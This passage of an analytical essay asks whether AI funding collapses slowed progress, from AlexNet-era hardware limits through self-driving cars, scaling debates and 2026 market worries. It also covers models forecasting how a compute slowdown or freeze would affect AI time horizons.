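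A rough calculation for AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, supports the argument. According to Epoch AI, it trained on 1.2 million images for five to six days, using two graphics cards. Together the cards probably performed about a trillion operations a second, so the run took about 500,000 trillion operations. The Bell Labs postcode network of 1989 took three days to train on a workstation, at a calculated speed of about 6 million operations a second. The fastest supercomputers of 1990 had a peak speed of about 20 billion operations a second, and the table is based on an assumed working speed of half that.

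| Machine | Operations per second | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Workstation, 1989 | 6 million | 2,600 years |
| Fastest supercomputer, 1990 | 10 billion | 19 months |
| Two graphics cards, 2012 | 1 trillion | 5–6 days |

Nobody would have given one experiment 19 months on the world's fastest computer, and researchers need many runs to get a design right. If the speed of an ordinary computer doubled every 18 months after 1989, then by about 2006 one could have trained AlexNet in a year. Graphics chips, developed for video games, then made training many times faster.

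AlexNet also needed labelled images, which came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that Fei-Fei Li's group released in 2009. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how Li kept working on it for more than two years despite discouragement and a strained research budget. More money might have produced ImageNet sooner, but not before people had put millions of photographs on the web.

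The hardware explanation has a weakness, because better methods can make up for slower computers. By 2019 researchers could match AlexNet with 1/44 of the computation. With those methods, one computer running for a year could have matched AlexNet by about 1998. Many of the improvements came from experiments on much faster machines, so researchers in the 1990s would not have found them all, but a larger field might have found some.

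### Mathematical barriers

*The Mathematics of AI Winters*, by Miquel Noguer i Alonso and David Pacheco Aznar, points to formal limits on what the methods of the time could do. It claims only that these limits made the leading methods fragile, not that theorems caused the winters.

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved one of the limits for a network with two on-off hidden units and one output unit. Deciding whether any weights make the network fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, which means that a fast method that always gave the right answer would also lead to fast methods for thousands of other problems that seem hard.

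Neither this theorem nor any other hardness result in *The Mathematics of AI Winters* depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponential time. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof. The refutation does not settle whether 3-SAT or any other NP-complete problem has a truly fast solution.

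But Blum and Rivest's theorem was as true in 2012 as in 1990, so it cannot explain why neural networks succeeded when they did. It concerns fitting the training data perfectly in the worst case. A network can be useful without a perfect fit, and its training method doesn't have to work on every possible dataset.

Neural networks could also work despite the statistical limits. Under the theory of the time, a network with 10,000 weights needed about 32 million examples to guarantee that its error rate on new data would be within five percentage points of its error rate in training. This gave researchers a reason to distrust neural networks, but the postcode network of 1989, which had nearly 10,000 weights, read about 95% of new digits correctly after learning from only 7,291 examples.

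Vanishing gradients, the shrinking of the error signal as it passes back through a network, were a more serious obstacle. The slope of the S-shaped curve is never more than a quarter, so if the weights are about 1, the signal shrinks to less than a millionth of its size over ten layers, and the early layers hardly learn. Sepp Hochreiter analysed the problem in 1991. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio published a way to choose the starting weights so that signals stay about the same size from layer to layer. Another remedy was to replace the S-shaped curve with a function that leaves positive signals unchanged.

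Neither remedy needs a faster computer, yet 19 years passed between Hochreiter's analysis and Glorot and Bengio's solution. This delay is the best evidence that a larger research community would have saved time in the second winter. It is not conclusive, because researchers could do few experiments with deep networks until computers became faster.

### Did the winter help?

Haigh suggests that the winter had benefits, writing in Communications of the ACM that "loss of faith in formerly dominant approaches created space for new ideas". Two general conferences had dominated AI in the 1980s, but by the early 2010s researchers had spread across about a dozen more specialised ones. Rodney Brooks, who took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, built robots that reacted directly to their surroundings instead of planning from an internal model. By the early 2000s his company, iRobot, had millions of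 robot vacuum cleaners in use. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published a textbook that emphasised probability and gave neural networks a chapter, and it soon became the standard AI textbook.

The dates weaken this argument. IBM had a working statistical speech recogniser by 1984, Judea Pearl was developing Bayesian networks by the mid-1980s, and the backpropagation paper appeared in 1986. All of this came before the crash, so the loss of faith did not produce these ideas, though it may have helped them spread. Haigh himself describes neural networks as marginal until the 2010s, so they gained little from the loss of faith before then.

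In 1984, Roger Schank complained that companies were hiring researchers away from hard problems. This gives Haigh some support, because it suggests that a boom can slow research too. But AI could have become more varied without losing its grants, and the loss most affected young researchers, who were the most likely to take up a new approach.

### A range for the delay

The delay to backpropagation was between zero and 12 years. It was 12 years only if a more receptive field would have adopted Werbos's method as soon as he finished his thesis. In that case, machines that read postcodes and cheques might also have arrived several years earlier. Many AI laboratories in the 1970s had computers fast enough to train the postcode network in 17 days.

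Little of that lead would have lasted until 2012. Even if researchers had used backpropagation since 1975, they would still have had to wait for the web and for cheap, fast chips. AlexNet appeared only three years after ImageNet and about five years after graphics chips became easy to program for other purposes. To succeed much sooner, a group in the early 2000s would have had to collect its own images and pay for a large cluster of ordinary computers. A reasonable estimate of the delay in image recognition is therefore zero to ten years, and more likely less than five.

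No comparable range is possible for AI as a whole. The estimate for neural networks relies on knowing which ideas eventually worked and when someone first had them. If the cuts ended a promising line of research that nobody resumed, there is no later success to measure the delay from.

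## Have recent waves of disappointment coincided with slower progress?

AI systems kept improving through four recent waves of disappointment. Self-driving cars arrived years later than their makers had promised, but they got better. In late 2024 one way of improving language models was giving smaller gains, but developers had already found another. The disappointment over the launch of GPT-5 in 2025 and the market worries of late 2026 both came while the best systems were improving at least as fast as before. Investors put more money into AI through most of this period, so these episodes can show whether disappointment is a sign of slower progress, but not how a long loss of funding would affect progress.

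### Self-driving cars

In the summer of 2018, fears of a new AI winter centred on self-driving cars, as Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* reported. Elon Musk of Tesla had said in 2015 that a fully autonomous car would be on the road in 2018. General Motors had promised one for 2019 and Ford for 2021. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The AI researcher Filip Piekniewski argued that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was slowing down in general.

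A self-driving test car carries a safety driver who takes over when the software fails. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, said developers would have to reduce these interventions by more than 60% every year to launch in the early 2020s, and he did not believe they were anywhere near that pace. Popular Science put the actual reduction at 20% in some years and less than 10% in others. A thousandfold reduction takes about seven and a half years at 60% a year and 31 years at 20%.

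Companies that test in California report such interventions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, reported one for every 5,600 miles in 2017 and one for every 30,000 miles in 2020. Its intervention rate therefore fell by about 43% a year, slower than Moore's target but twice as fast as Popular Science's figure for a good year. In 2021 Waymo did more of its testing on San Francisco's busy streets, and the rate rose to one intervention every 8,000 miles. Companies also have some discretion over which interventions count, so these figures are only rough evidence of progress.

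Piekniewski's wider claim proved less accurate. In October 2018 Google published BERT, a language model that beat the previous best average score on GLUE, a collection of language tests, by more than seven points.

The owners of self-driving companies lost patience later. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint company, Argo AI, in October 2022, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. GM's subsidiary Cruise lost its California permits a year later, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. Waymo grew quickly over the same period. The first three figures below come from Waymo, and the last comes from California's regulator.

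| Date | Waymo rides per week |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 |
| August 2024 | 100,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| September 2026 | 357,000 in California alone |

The September figure was a record for California (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). By then Waymo ran a driverless service in 13 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

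A ride count depends on how many cars a company buys as well as on how well they drive. Hubbard also points out that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half their miles, which matters for profits but not for judging how well the cars drive. Insurance claims are a better measure of that. In 2024, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared 25 million driverless miles with the claims records of human drivers, and found that the driverless cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Waymo had an interest in the result, but the difference is large.

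The pessimists of 2018 were right about the dates for self-driving cars but wrong to expect a general slowdown. Argo and Cruise closed while their competitor Waymo was expanding rapidly, so their closures are poor evidence of a capability plateau. Waymo's owner had paid for the work since 2009, much as IBM paid for speech recognition when DARPA did not.

### Smaller gains from larger training runs

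In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic a few days later. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had long argued for larger models, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text.

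Researchers already knew that each improvement cost more than the one before. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's prediction error falls slowly as training compute grows:

error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute cuts the error by 11%, since it multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. The next 11% cut takes ten times as much compute again. If prices stayed the same, a laboratory that had paid $100 million for one such improvement would pay about $1 billion for the next. Larger models also need more text, and that December Sutskever told a conference that there was "but one internet".

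Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, offered another way to use compute. In training, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming tasks, and the computer adjusts the model's connection strengths to make successful attempts more likely. The model learns to check its work and try another approach when it gets stuck. Developers can use more compute for this training or let the model write for longer on each question.

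OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, two months before the gloomy reports. In December 2024 it announced o3, which scored 76% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which the company's standard model, GPT-4o, had scored 5%. Orion came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Its larger training run had helped, but the reasoning method helped far more. On problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, OpenAI reported scores of 9% for GPT-4o, 37% for GPT-4.5 and 87% for o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model.

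Broader measures suggest that progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, had been rising by about 8 points a year until around April 2024, and by about 15 points a year since then. The news reports of a slowdown were probably right about pre-training, but readers were wrong to take them as evidence about AI as a whole. When hand-written rules reached a similar limit in the late 1980s, neural networks still needed about 20 years of faster chips and more data, whereas products using a newer method were already on sale in 2024.

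However, reasoning training works best when a computer can check the answer. The large gains in mathematics and programming may therefore overstate progress in work that is harder to check, such as judging which findings in a report matter.

Algorithmic progress caused the biggest market shock of those months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that rivalled o1 at a much lower price, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. Ma (2026) recalls in *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* that DeepSeek's success made investors doubt that AI companies needed to spend so much.

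### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. The launch presentation included badly drawn charts, and so many users complained about losing GPT-4o that the company brought it back within days. The New Yorker published an essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport called *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that month that investors were overexcited about AI.

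METR's measurements show no slowdown. It estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 17 minutes, up from about an hour and a half for o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. If this task length doubled every seven months, it would have grown by about 44% between the two releases, and METR's estimates grew by about 50%. The uncertainty is large, since METR's range for GPT-5 ran from one hour to four and a half.

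Much of the disappointment came from the name, which led people to expect GPT-5 to surpass the best existing models by as much as GPT-4 had surpassed GPT-3. But OpenAI had released o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so GPT-5 was a modest improvement on the models people were already using. By METR's estimates, GPT-5's time horizon was still some 27 times as long as GPT-4's, which was about five minutes.

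The launch was also a poor test of whether larger training runs still helped. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had focused more on reasoning. The disappointment did not reduce funding either, since corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025.

### Money and mood in late 2026

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's own expectations. These figures come from a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Annualised revenue usually means a recent period's revenue scaled up to a year, so $50 billion would be about $4.2 billion a month. Until then OpenAI had been growing fast, by 50% between the second and third quarters, according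 to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

The report partly blames the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. One early tester "genuinely hated" some aspects of it and preferred a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic for programming, although he was impressed by how well GPT-6.2 could operate a computer. OpenAI was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. It expected to use up $45 billion in cash this year, and a source told Forlini that it had $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that rate.

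Demand for AI may not have stalled when OpenAI's revenue did. Google's latest model was taking market share, and Anthropic had won many business customers. Landymore reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering ever. On 4 December its shares were trading 45% above their initial price. The same day, Nvidia's shares fell 8%, and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, fell 12%. Forlini attributes these falls partly to the news about OpenAI and partly to a Senate hearing the day before, at which Nvidia's chief executive testified.

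Total spending was still growing quickly. The five largest American cloud companies expected to spend at least $800 billion on data centres, chips and other AI infrastructure in 2026, 94% more than in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Boom or Bubble?*. Shares in AI companies fell in November, and lenders were charging many of these companies more, but this is not yet an AI winter.

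The way companies pay for this growth worries regulators, including the Bank of England, which published its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) on 26 November. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice as much as last year and about 8% of all bonds from financially strong companies. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) puts the hyperscalers' total exposure at just over $4 trillion, which is not a forecast of losses but the sum of their debt, leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment.

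The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Suppose, for example, that a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI laboratory, which spends the money on the cloud company's computers. The cloud company can report $10 billion in sales even though no outside customer has paid for anything. If investors then lose confidence in the laboratory, the cloud company loses the value of its investment and a large customer.

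Ruchir Sharma, chairman of Rockefeller International, made a broader case for an AI bubble in Foreign Affairs in October. Huxiu published a Chinese translation, *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026). Sharma finds all four of his signs of a bubble in AI: prices are too high, too many people hold the shares, and there is too much investment and too much debt. The ten largest companies in the S&P 500 are all important in AI and make up almost 40% of the index's value. Over the past year, private spending on building data centres grew by about 50%, while other American construction shrank by 5%. Sharma expects rising interest rates in the bond market to end the boom, because companies that depend on borrowing could no longer expand.

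But Sharma does not think the technology is failing. He cites a 2018 study that found major bubbles around all the most revolutionary innovations of the past two centuries, and he thinks AI's great potential caused this one. He expects that after a crash, most of the roughly 70,000 AI start-ups will face a shakeout and a few survivors will keep improving the technology. The economist Jared Bernstein similarly told Krugman (2026), in *bubbel trubbel*, that the boom was "probably a bubble" but that AI was likely to raise productivity significantly. Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, argues that investment far ahead of revenue is not unusual and need not end in disaster.

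Other critics do make a claim about capability. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) argues that marketing has vastly overstated what current AI can achieve. A February 2026 essay in American Affairs predicts that language models will not improve enough in the near term to stem the industry's losses. It argues that unless customers become much more productive, AI companies will not earn the revenue they forecast, and the boom will collapse.

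The part of that argument about revenue is still plausible. Ma reports an estimate by the research firm Gartner that owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn a 12% return. That would be $1.7 trillion a year over five years, or 34 times OpenAI's annualised revenue.

Predictions of a crash have a poor record so far. Ma lists warnings that accompanied Nvidia's rise past each trillion dollars in value, DeepSeek's release, and Altman's remarks about a bubble. Each time, earnings kept growing and share prices recovered. In March, John Higgins of the consultancy Capital Economics told Fortune (2026) that the bubble had arguably already burst, judging by valuations alone. Past recoveries don't show that the next fall will be brief, though, and borrowing costs were higher this autumn than at any time in more than 20 years. *Can soaring AI avoid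 a crash landing?* (Mathis, 2026) describes a milder possibility, in which investors start choosing between AI companies instead of funding everything connected with AI.

### Capability in 2026

The best test scores rose sharply over the same period.

| Test | Earlier best result | Later best result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | About 5% in July 2025 | 97.6% in September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% in March 2026 | 79% in November 2026 |
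| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 in August 2025 | 174 in November 2026 |

FrontierMath's hardest tier consists of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the September record and solved the last remaining problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported that month. Epoch AI had revised the questions since 2025, so the two scores are not exactly comparable, but the revision cannot plausibly explain a rise of more than 90 points. ARC-AGI-3 is an interactive test set in unfamiliar environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all of the environments when the test appeared. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored the 79%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

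Fable 5.2 also holds the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a score of 174, five points above the previous best. The index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points equals about four months of progress. Epoch AI set the scale so that GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen by 24 points in the 15 months since GPT-5's disappointing launch, compared with about 17 at the earlier rate.

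METR's time horizons lengthened too. In February 2026 it first estimated Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's model, at 14.5 hours, about six times its original figure for GPT-5, though it had changed its set of tasks in between. The range for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

These results contradict the American Affairs essay's forecast about problem-solving, at least on tests with clear answers. GPT-6.2 is also an odd symbol of stagnation. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index in November, so the model that disappointed customers was one of the two most capable public models in the world by that measure.

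### How tests mislead

A test can hide progress when it is too easy or too hard. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses an S-shaped curve to relate a model's ability to its score on each test. A simplified version is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

In the table, ability rises by the same amount at each step.

| Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | |
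| −2 | 12% | 10 |
| 0 | 50% | 38 |
| 2 | 88% | 38 |
| 4 | 98% | 10 |
| 6 | 99.8% | Under 2 |

Someone who saw only the last three scores would conclude that progress had nearly stopped, while someone who saw only the first three would think it had suddenly accelerated. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 from under 1% to 79% is probably partly due to this effect, since the best models passed through the steep middle of the curve within a few months.

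The index reduces the problem by jointly estimating the difficulty of many tests and the ability of many models. Hard tests can then separate the strongest models after easy tests no longer do. But the index still depends on its tests, most of which have short, checkable answers.

Scores also depend on how a tester runs the model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard one. OpenAI reported about 25% for o3 on FrontierMath when it announced the model in December 2024, but Epoch AI measured about 10% for the version released the following April. An announced record may therefore overstate the performance customers will get.

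Even an accurate score can overstate how useful a model is. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

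Graded by hand against this standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are nearly level on the index. The hand-graded results fit the complaints of GPT-6.2's early users better than the index does, and they may also help explain why evidence of economic benefits is still mixed. Some studies cited by the Council on Foreign Relations found faster productivity growth in fields such as software development and finance, while others found no measurable effect in industries that had adopted AI.

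Epoch AI's tasks come from a single organisation, and one round of results cannot show a trend. Models from a year earlier may have fallen much further short. Testers would have to give later models the same tasks and grade them the same way to find out whether usefulness is rising as fast as test scores.

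## Would a funding collapse today stop progress?

A funding collapse today would probably slow AI much more than the earlier winters did, but it would not stop progress at once. During those winters, researchers got faster computers because banks, offices and later video gamers paid for better chips. Chips still improve because of demand from outside AI, but most of the recent growth in training compute has come from AI companies spending more.

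### What AI money buys

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) splits the growth in AI's effective compute into three factors. The computing power that chips provide per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, as it has for six decades. Companies' spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these explain why the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. Better algorithms multiply that annual growth by about three.

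If spending on training stopped growing, better chips would still increase the compute used in the largest runs about 1.5-fold a year, compared with fourfold now. Training compute grew at that slower pace in the decades before 2010, doubling about every 20 months. Cutting spending by a third would cancel a year's improvement in chips.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in the full year. According to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026), that is nearly three times what they spent two years ago. Some of the money pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services, but AI accounts for most of the increase.

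Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 companies had bought computing capacity equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, of which the equivalent of about 16 million was operating. The world's stock tripled during that year. The capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from about sixfold in 2023.

### From compute to time horizon

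Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what slower growth in compute would do to time horizons. They start by assuming that time horizon (Y) depends only on effective compute, which is training compute (C) multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms (A):

Y = F(A × C)

Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute (E):

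rate of improvement in A = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here k is a constant, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

growth of A = k × E^λ ÷ A^β

As algorithms get better, A^β rises and growth slows, unless laboratories also run more experiments. If experimental compute grows steadily, the growth of A settles at the rate where A^β and E^λ rise equally fast:

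growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Now suppose that a 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ%. The growth rates of C and A add up, so:

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Finally, Whitfill and his colleagues assume that laboratories divide their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions. C and E then grow at the same rate as total compute, and the last two equations combine into one:

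growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

If γ and λ/β stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon. (These are continuous growth rates, so tripling in a year counts as ln 3, or 1.10.)

The researchers infer that γ is constant from the steady exponential growth of both compute and time horizon between 2019 and 2025. But compute never slowed in those years, and anything else that improved steadily would fit the data equally well, so the trends alone cannot show what a slowdown would do.

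### The test and the forecast

Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to separate the effect of compute from that of time. The models in each family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. If γ is constant, time horizon plotted against compute on logarithmic scales should form a straight line with the same slope for both families.

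The 30 data points fit this prediction well. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each group of results, and 95% after the researchers adjusted for models with an inefficient balance of size and training data. They estimated γ at about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. However, they inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other tests. The comparison also tests only the link from compute to time horizon, not the assumption about experiments and algorithms.

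The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would then complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth needed to reach them comes after the slowdown.

The delays could be even longer. The largest models in the Llama and Qwen test fell slightly below the straight line, which may mean extra compute helps less at larger scales. When the researchers allowed for this, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

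Time horizons measured since the forecast have exceeded the old trend. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's level in August 2025 would have given about four hours by February 2026, when METR estimated 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If the time horizon doubles every seven months from that estimate, it will reach a working month of about 167 hours in early 2028. That is about when OpenAI expected its compute to start growing more slowly, so most of the four-year delay for this milestone would disappear. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, so the date is rough. The model's main prediction remains untested, because the growth of the leading laboratories' compute has not yet slowed.

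### Halving purchases and freezing compute

OpenAI's projections describe slower growth, not a crash. Two illustrations, neither of them a forecast, show what the same model implies for a crash.

In the first, the world's stock of AI chips triples from 10 million to 30 million in a year, so companies buy 20 million. A crash then halves purchases to 10 million the next year, and the stock grows by 33%, to 40 million. The continuous growth rate falls from 1.10 to 0.29, or 26% of what it was. If laboratories' compute follows the same path, the doubling time for a time horizon lengthens from 7 months to about 27. If companies buy another 10 million chips the year after, the stock grows by only 25%, and the doubling time lengthens to 34 months.

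Halving the money would slow progress less than halving the number of chips. Each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute as it did the year before, so companies would still buy three quarters as much compute as they did that year. The stock of compute would grow by 50%, and the time horizon would double about every 19 months.

In the second illustration, compute stops growing altogether. The proportional rule then gives no progress at all, but it describes only the rate at which growth eventually settles. Until then, researchers can keep experimenting on the machines they have. With E fixed, the equation for algorithms has this solution after t years:

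A(t) ÷ A(0) = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

Here g is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency at the moment of the freeze. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have been improving about 3.5-fold a year, so g is ln 3.5, or 1.25. If β is 1, efficiency improves by a factor of 1 + 1.25 × 3, or about 4.8, in three years. Without the freeze, it would improve 43-fold. The table also shows results for other values of β, and the time horizon calculated with the estimate of 0.45 for γ.

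| How fast ideas get harder to find (β) | Algorithmic gain in three years | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no harder) | 43-fold | 5.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 8.3-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 1 | 4.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 2 | 2.9-fold | 1.6-fold |

At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the time horizon would grow about 35-fold in three years. A freeze would therefore slow progress severely even if ideas never got harder to find, because larger training runs would no longer contribute. But progress would continue for years, and a time horizon that doubles in three years has not plateaued.

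The starting rate of 3.5-fold a year is itself uncertain. The researchers' 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

### Do better algorithms need bigger computers?

The freeze calculation assumes that a better algorithm is equally useful on any computer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They found that many of the gains depend on scale.

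Researchers removed individual improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Even with estimates from other research for improvements they could not test, the total reduction in compute was less than 100-fold.

They then compared LSTM networks with the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, at several sizes. To reach an easy target, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the compute that the LSTM needed. To reach a harder one, it needed only a twenty-ninth. The advantage grew with scale, so the researchers extended the trend to the computing budgets of 2023:

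| Source of improvement | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Does it grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early Transformers | 352-fold | Yes |
| A better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | No |

These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold. The first two account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale, the natural way to divide up gains that multiply.

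On this account, much of what looked like steady algorithmic progress came from using a few good ideas on ever larger computers. If compute stopped growing, these gains would stop too, and algorithms would improve more slowly than the freeze calculation implies. Gundlach and colleagues add that limited compute makes good ideas harder to recognise, since an idea that works best at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test.

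However, the figure of 352 is a long extrapolation, because the largest Transformer in their scaling experiments had about 29 million adjustable weights, far fewer than any leading model. Their analysis also stops in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training.

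The result has another possible explanation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected more compute every year. If compute were scarce for a long time, they would have reason to look instead for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

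*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides some evidence of such savings. Across 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold. Among the highest-scoring models, however, compute explained 80–90% of performance. The best model's training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while algorithmic improvements shared across the field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

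The result for the best models probably understates the contribution of algorithms, because the best model in the last part of the dataset was GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model. Even so, the contrast suggests that after a crash the best systems might improve slowly while small, cheap ones kept catching up. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) similarly argues that smaller developers will catch up in the long run as long as shared algorithmic progress does not fall to zero.

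Algorithmic progress also depends on AI funding because researchers need salaries. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. It also reports that staff numbers at AI laboratories have grown by about 140% a year since ChatGPT appeared. If steady progress takes a workforce that more than doubles every year, ideas are getting harder to find, and a hiring freeze would slow algorithmic progress. But the two estimates cover mostly different years, so they are only weak evidence that ideas are getting harder to find.

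### AI that does AI research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the only limit on research, so adding researchers, human or AI, makes no difference. When they added human staff to the model, halving the growth of compute still reduced the growth of time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% before. AI researchers could matter more, because their number and ability can grow much faster than those of a human workforce.

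AI companies already use coding agents heavily. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of them, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month. That figure doesn't measure what the researchers achieve with the agents. Cunningham and colleagues cite a more direct comparison by Anthropic, in which AI and human researchers made decisions about AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models.

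Cunningham and colleagues ask when this help would become strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more staff or compute. They estimate that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points. For progress to keep accelerating, that rise has to make research at least 1% more productive, which is equivalent to about 15% for each full point.

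Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point gained on the index has actually raised productivity by about 9%. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them four times as productive. The benefit was close to zero in early 2025, and the company's best model had gained 16 points since then. Sixteen successive gains of 9% multiply to about four. The engineers probably overstated the benefit, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, but the effect per point also seems to be rising.

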